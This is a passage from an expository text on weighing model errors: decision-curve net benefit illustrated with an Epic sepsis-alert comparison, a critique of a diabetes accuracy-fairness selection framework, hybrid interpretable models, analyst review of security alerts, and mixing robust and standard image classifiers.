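Decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, weighs errors in a similar way in medicine. It starts from a treatment threshold, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

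For a threshold t and n patients, the net benefit of a model is

true positives / n − (false positives / n) · t / (1 − t)

The last factor converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) sets the threshold t so that (1 − t)/t equals the benefit of treating a patient who needs treatment divided by the harm of treating one who does not. If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the threshold is 5%.

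This example compares version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, using the earlier figures, with a more readable model invented for the example. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, the Epic model caught 20 of 33 sepsis cases and raised 120 false alerts, while the invented model catches 18 cases and raises 90 false alerts. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 hospitalizations. A net benefit of 13.7 is equivalent to catching 13.7 cases with no false alerts.

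| Treatment threshold | False alerts worth one case | Treat everyone as an alert | Epic model | Readable model | Never alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 23.2 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | −17.9 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −74.4 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −208.8 | −10.0 | −4.5 | 0 |

Each strategy is best at one of these thresholds. The Epic model catches two more cases than the readable one but raises 30 more false alerts, so it is better when a hospital would accept more than 15 false alerts to catch one more case, which means a threshold below 6.25%.

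*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a quick way to check whether a model is worth using. A model is better than never alerting if the share of its alerts that are correct is above the hospital's treatment threshold, and better than alerting for every patient if the share of unflagged patients who have the condition is below it. For the Epic model at this alert setting, these shares are 14% and 1.5%, so it is useful only to hospitals with a treatment threshold between 1.5% and 14%.

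The example keeps each model's alert setting fixed. In a full decision curve, the setting changes with the treatment threshold, so the model flags every patient whose predicted risk exceeds that threshold. This requires well-calibrated probabilities, which Epic's score does not provide. Net benefit can therefore show when a model underestimates every patient's risk, an error that AUC does not detect.

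Doctors can set a reasonable range of thresholds in advance, instead of agreeing on one, and look for a model that is best throughout the range. For example, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* used a range of 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral for further checks at the 5% threshold, and 2.3 times as bad at 30%.

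Researchers disagree somewhat about how to treat small differences in net benefit. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) adds that more data may be desirable before changing current practice if the net benefit is too uncertain. A hospital replacing a working system can usually wait for more data, but one that has to choose between two new systems today should take the one with the higher estimated net benefit.

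Net benefit does not include accountability or the time it takes to understand an alert. In the example, the Epic model's advantage at a 5% threshold is only 0.4 cases per 1,000 hospitalizations. A hospital could reasonably give that up for a model its doctors can check.

### A three-stage framework tested on people with diabetes

In *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2025), Yang, Liao and colleagues tested a procedure that balances accuracy with fairness. They used records of 9,635 people with type 2 diabetes from a trial at 77 clinical sites in North America. The models predicted who would have a heart attack or a stroke within five years. During follow-up, 9.1% of the participants had a heart attack and 2% a stroke.

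The first stage assesses each model's AUC, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy. The researchers chose the cut-off that maximised a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with sensitivity counting twice as much. They measured fairness with the Relative Parity of Performance Scores (RPPS):

RPPS = 1 − max |AUCₛ − AUC| / AUC

Here AUCₛ is the AUC within one group, such as women, and the maximum is taken over all groups. XGBoost's AUC for heart attacks was 0.695 overall, 0.655 for men and 0.753 for women. The AUC for women deviates most from the overall AUC, by 8.3%, which gives an RPPS of 0.917.

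The second stage selects a model by calculating

w · accuracy + (1 − w) · RPPS

for weights w from 0 to 1, with RPPS measured by gender. GLMnet, a logistic regression that shrinks unhelpful weights towards zero, scored highest for heart attacks at most weights. For stroke, the choice depended on the weight. A small optimised decision tree came first for weights up to 0.2, GLMnet from 0.25 to 0.6, and a random forest from 0.65. The researchers assumed that users want a balance and chose GLMnet for both outcomes.

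The third stage is to explain the chosen model using SHAP, plots of how predictions change with each feature, and a test that shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much the AUC falls. A history of cardiovascular disease mattered most for predicting heart attacks, and blood sugar and blood pressure mattered most for predicting stroke. The methods sometimes disagreed. For heart attacks, for example, insulin treatment ranked high in the shuffling test but low by SHAP. A doctor can also read GLMnet's weights directly, and so needs these methods less than with a black box.

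GLMnet performed only slightly worse than the random forest for heart attacks, with an AUC of 0.704 against 0.716. For stroke, its AUC was 0.700, against 0.731 for another readable linear model. The test set probably contained only 50 to 60 people who had a stroke, so this difference and many of the fairness differences could be due to chance.

More seriously, the selection formula would score a useless rule, one that gives everyone the same low risk, higher than every model in the study at every weight. Such a rule has an AUC of 0.5 in every group, so its RPPS is a perfect 1. It would also be 98% accurate for stroke and 91% for heart attacks. Setting a minimum sensitivity or AUC before any weighing would exclude it.

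Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Naive Bayes has a reported accuracy of 0.420 for heart attacks, but accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, which are reported as 0.563 and 0.768. The decision tree's reported RPPS for stroke is lower than GLMnet's, so the decision tree should not have come first when fairness had the most weight. The exact weights at which the preferred model changes are therefore unreliable.

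GLMnet's probabilities would need rescaling before a doctor could compare them with a treatment threshold. Its plots show a 70% risk of a heart attack for people with a history of cardiovascular disease. Since 36% of participants had such a history, at least 25% of all participants would have had heart attacks at that rate, but only 9.1% did. The model probably overestimates the risk because the researchers gave the rare outcome extra weight in training. The framework also doesn't test resilience, since the training and test patients came from the same trial.

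### Using an interpretable model for most cases

An organisation may be able to use different models for different cases. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) proposes letting an interpretable model replace a black box wherever the black box is more complex than necessary. In one such hybrid for predicting re-offending, three short rules based on age and previous crimes decide the cases they cover, and a random forest decides the rest. The hybrid's transparency is defined as the share of cases that the rules cover.

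Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, built a method that combines rules with a black box and lets the user set a minimum transparency. It can train the black box first and then find rules that correct some of its mistakes, or find the rules first and then train the black box to concentrate on the remaining cases. Concentrating on those cases improved the black box's test accuracy on them by up to 2.27 percentage points. On three datasets about re-offending, income and employment, the partly transparent hybrids performed as well as a black box alone, and sometimes better. But the rules made more errors as the required transparency rose.

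Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) found in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* that some hybrids send certain demographic groups to the black box far more often than others. A hybrid with 70% transparency could give readable decisions to 80% of one group and 50% of another half its size. The gap between groups was substantial when both parts of the hybrid handled many cases. In methods that search for optimal rules, adding a limit on this gap narrowed it considerably, with little effect on accuracy. A hospital should therefore report transparency separately for each group of patients.

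### Referring alerts to people

A security team can also have an analyst review alerts before acting on them. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculated the effect in an illustrative model in which analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review.

| Analyst capacity, as a share of alerts | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
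| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

More review prevents false alarms but causes more real attacks to be missed, because analysts wrongly dismiss some of them. If 1% of events are attacks, raising review capacity from 12% to 100% prevents about 137 false alarms for every additional attack missed. A team can compare that ratio with its own estimates of the cost of a missed attack and of the analysts' time. These results come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of a real team. Analysts in this design see only alerts, so they cannot catch an attack that the detector missed. Sending them some uncertain cases that raised no alert could help.

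### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

For images, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one. The mixture gives each class the probability

(1 − α) · standard + α · robust

where α is at least 0.5. Bai and colleagues make the standard classifier give its preferred class a probability of 1 and all others 0. Suppose α is 0.6 and the standard classifier chooses "dog". If the robust classifier gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the mixture gives "cat" 0.54 and "dog" 0.43, so the robust classifier prevails. If the robust classifier gives "cat" only 50% and "dog" 30%, the totals are 0.30 and 0.58, and the answer is "dog".

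This works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The method adjusts the robust classifier's outputs to widen that gap in confidence. It uses only three parameters and doesn't require retraining either network.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture was 7.86 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the best robust model without mixing, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. By the break-even formula, the mixture makes fewer errors overall unless attackers manipulate more than about 90% of the images. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that the mixture's clean accuracy was 4.27 points below that of the best standard model, a smaller gap than for any of the other 97 robust models in the main comparison.

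The mixture requires running two networks, and a person can't follow how either one works. The published results cover only images, so before using the method for phishing, a security team would have to check that its hardened detector is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, including on addresses that an attacker has altered.
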